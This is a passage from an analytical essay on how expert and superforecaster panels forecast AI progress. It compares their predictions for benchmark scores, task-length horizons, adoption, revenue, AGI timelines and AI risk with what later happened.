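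Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. He attributes part of the error to thinking in percentage points. Early on an S-curve, scores grow by a roughly constant factor, so going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 10% two years after the 2% score, while continued doubling gives 32%.

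The programming result is harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the panel's late-2025 forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore about two problems, and GPT-5.2 beat it by three.

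Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%, or eight of 15 problems. Whichever figure is right, the forecast was too low. But each problem is worth almost seven points, so the test gives only a rough measure of the error. The Institute also notes that the problems change over time and scores may be lower on later sets.

The third measure is a stricter version of METR's time horizon, in which a model must complete the tasks 80% of the time instead of 50%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the figure was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours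 and 6 minutes. Todd had forecast 6 hours by the end of the year and said in October that this seemed on track.

The panel's answers about longer tasks imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. But the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of managing eight-hour tasks. Eight hours is only 1.2 doublings beyond 3.4, so taking at least three years to get there means one doubling every two and a half years or more. Superforecasters answered 2028, which implies one every 10 to 20 months. The medians may come from different people, but the pattern suggests that many experts expected the trend to hold for the current year and fade soon afterwards. Such forecasts will look accurate at first, but would prove wrong if the old trend continued for one more year.

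The panel's forecasts for famous mathematics problems were too cautious, as were those in the 2024 researcher survey. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem at 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

Panellists had two main reasons for giving low probabilities. Some thought the problems needed conceptual breakthroughs beyond the current kind of AI. Others pointed to the prize rules, which require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award. The solution bears only on the first reason. A panellist who relied on the waiting period may have been right about the date of the award without making any claim about what AI could do. The probability alone does not show whether a panellist doubted AI's capability or expected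 an institution to be slow to accept the result.

### The wrong starting point for adoption

The error in the forecast for working hours resembles the errors in the capability forecasts, but it may have come from the starting figure that panellists saw beside the question. That figure was 2%, from an early version of a study by other researchers. A later version estimated that people used generative AI in between 1.6% and 6.6% of US working hours in November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%.

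| Starting share in 2024 | Growth to 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2% (shown to the panel) | 2.9 times |
| 3.35% (used by Karger and colleagues) | 1.7 times |
| 4.1% (the later midpoint) | 1.4 times |

Someone who started from 2% and forecast 4% expected use to double. Based on the later midpoint, use grew by less than half. If that midpoint is right, the forecasters underestimated the level of use and overestimated the speed of adoption. But the range runs from 1.6% to 6.6%, so use could have more than tripled or fallen, and we cannot tell from this comparison whether AI spread faster than the panel expected.

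The gap of 1.7 percentage points is also small compared with the panel's uncertainty. When Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' forecasts for 2025, the standard deviation was 5.7 points. For 2030 it was 22 points, with a quarter of experts expecting 9% or less and another quarter expecting 30% or more. Checking which of those two groups is closer will have to wait several years, but not until 2050.

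Revenue gives a clearer sign that adoption beat expectations. Even AI 2027 forecast that the leading company's revenue would be $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue by the end of the year may be too high. However, revenue depends on prices and on how heavily a few customers use AI, as well as on how many people use it, so it can rise quickly while most firms change very little.

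### What the absence of an economic effect shows

Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This is weak evidence that they understood the economics, because people who expect no boom and people who expect one in the 2030s would both have given that answer.

Growth figures can also mix the effects of using AI with those of building it. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025 came from the AI boom, which was mainly investment. Building data centres adds to GDP whether or not the AI systems inside them ever raise productivity.

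LEAP's employment questions are more specific. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. In Wave 4, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies would have a year of experience or less. The share had fallen from 15% in 2023 to 7%, and the median expert expected it to stay near 7% until 2040. Some panellists blamed AI and others blamed the wider economy, so even an accurate forecast would not show which explanation was right.

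### Is capability the part forecasters got most wrong?

Todd's comparison supports that conclusion, since the two test scores arrived four or five years early and the adoption measures five to fourteen months early. But the evidence has several weaknesses.

Early checks of long-range forecasts can reveal underestimates but not yet overestimates. If AI has already scored above 75% in 2026, a forecast of 75% by 2030 was too low, but if the score is stuck at 20%, the forecast could still prove right. Questions due at the end of 2025 and 2026 do not have this bias, and results exceeded those forecasts too, but by less.

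The set of measures is also small. Todd's review covers five of his own LEAP forecasts, while the panel had answered roughly fifty questions by its tenth wave. Three of the five concern mathematics or programming, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right, and none concerns robots or other physical work. Todd chose the measures after seeing how they had turned out. He also has a stake in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He reports his own errors, though, and the two LEAP forecasts that missed his stated range both predicted slower progress than occurred.

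A test with a maximum score can also exaggerate how early a result came. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 97%. AI scored 94% in September 2026, only three points lower but more than three years earlier. At 94%, the test has almost no room left to record improvement, so it cannot measure how much further AI will go. The test's 100% limit is not evidence about the ceiling on AI's share of office work.

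Todd also finds that superforecasters underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. LEAP's task-length forecasts don't fit this ranking of superforecasters and experts, because superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks two years earlier than experts did. The finding about company leaders depends on how one reads their statements. Elon Musk said in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. There are no agreed criteria for judging this, so his supporters and critics can each claim to be right.

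Even so, the errors in the capability forecasts were consistently underestimates. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other AI tests. Todd's conclusion is therefore fairly safe for tests of mathematics and programming but still unproven for capability as a whole.

### How far the panel moved

In spring 2026 the Institute repeated a question from the first wave for the first time. It asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

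Among those who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but hardly changed for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. One level is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so a participant could change their mind substantially and still be among the 74%.

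*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The large moves look mostly like noise. If the percentages describe the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about 40 people rose and 29 fell by more than one level. If each of them had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five. The shift in the averages is better evidence of a real change, particularly among superforecasters.

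The most important forecast, the average expert's probability that AI would reach level 9 or higher by 2040, rose only slightly, from 32% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. The larger change was a move towards the middle, with the share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rising from 38% to 53%.

The same wave included a question about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a strong professional (90th percentile) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human. Panellists gave the chance that most LEAP members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the likely year if so. This separates "never" from "very late", which AI Impacts' fitted curves could not do.

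The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. These answers imply only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%), although people sometimes quote that year as the panel's date. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, which the median expert gave for 2050 and 2065, so the date is about 2057. This is approximate because the medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.

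### Later waves and the pace of AI

Waves 9 and 10, between May and July 2026, covered risks and benefits under different rates of AI progress to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* give these medians for experts.

| Forecast | If slow | If rapid |
|---|---|---|
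| Chance by 2100 that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths in 2050 from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 | 95 |

The pace of AI affects these catastrophe estimates more than it affected the economists' growth forecasts. If two people accept the catastrophe figures in the table and treat moderate progress as slow, the one who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should put the risk at 2.8%, and the one who gives it 40% should put it at 5.2%, almost twice as high. The same disagreement about timing would change the forecast for growth to 2030 by only about a third of a percentage point.

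Experts also expected rapid progress to raise growth in advanced economies to 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected 3.5% for the United States in the late 2040s. The two forecasts come from different groups and cover different countries, so the higher figure doesn't show that anyone became more optimistic. Panellists expected almost no change in life satisfaction, whatever the pace of AI progress.

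Wave 9 also shows how exact scoring rules can miss the event people had in mind. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models.

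### Did the surprises change anything else?

The surprises up to May 2026 had little visible effect on the panel's wider views. By then AI had passed the 2030 median on the programming test and was well ahead of Todd's path on FrontierMath. Yet the chance experts gave to an impact at level 9 or above had risen by only three points, and their date for AGI was twenty years after their date for eight-hour software tasks. Many of them apparently think AI's progress in programming and mathematics is a poor guide to its progress in other non-physical work.

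This does not show which part of their forecast stayed the same. Impact by 2040 depends on when advanced AI arrives, how far it can go and how fast it is adopted. An expert could expect advanced AI sooner than before, expect firms to take longer to use it, and give the same answer. The AGI question allows for a possible ceiling, with a 20% chance that the system does not arrive before 2100, but the panel has no earlier answer to compare it with.

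The largest surprises also came after Wave 10 closed on 7 July. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about two months later. The panel's steady forecasts in the spring therefore don't show how its members reacted to events in the autumn.

Murphy and colleagues hope that accuracy on near-term questions will eventually show whose long-term forecasts to trust. But *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the Institute's earlier tournament that had come due by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters did equally well overall. The two groups' median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI had differed about eightfold, and three years of results gave no reason to prefer either group's estimate.

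LEAP plans to repeat more of its early questions, starting in its second year. The most useful test would ask the same people about working hours and AI capability again in one wave. If panellists bring their capability dates forward by years but keep their 18% forecast for AI-assisted working hours in 2030, they believe that something other than capability limits adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. If they also raise the 18%, they are closer to Kokotajlo's group, which expects capable AI to speed its own spread.
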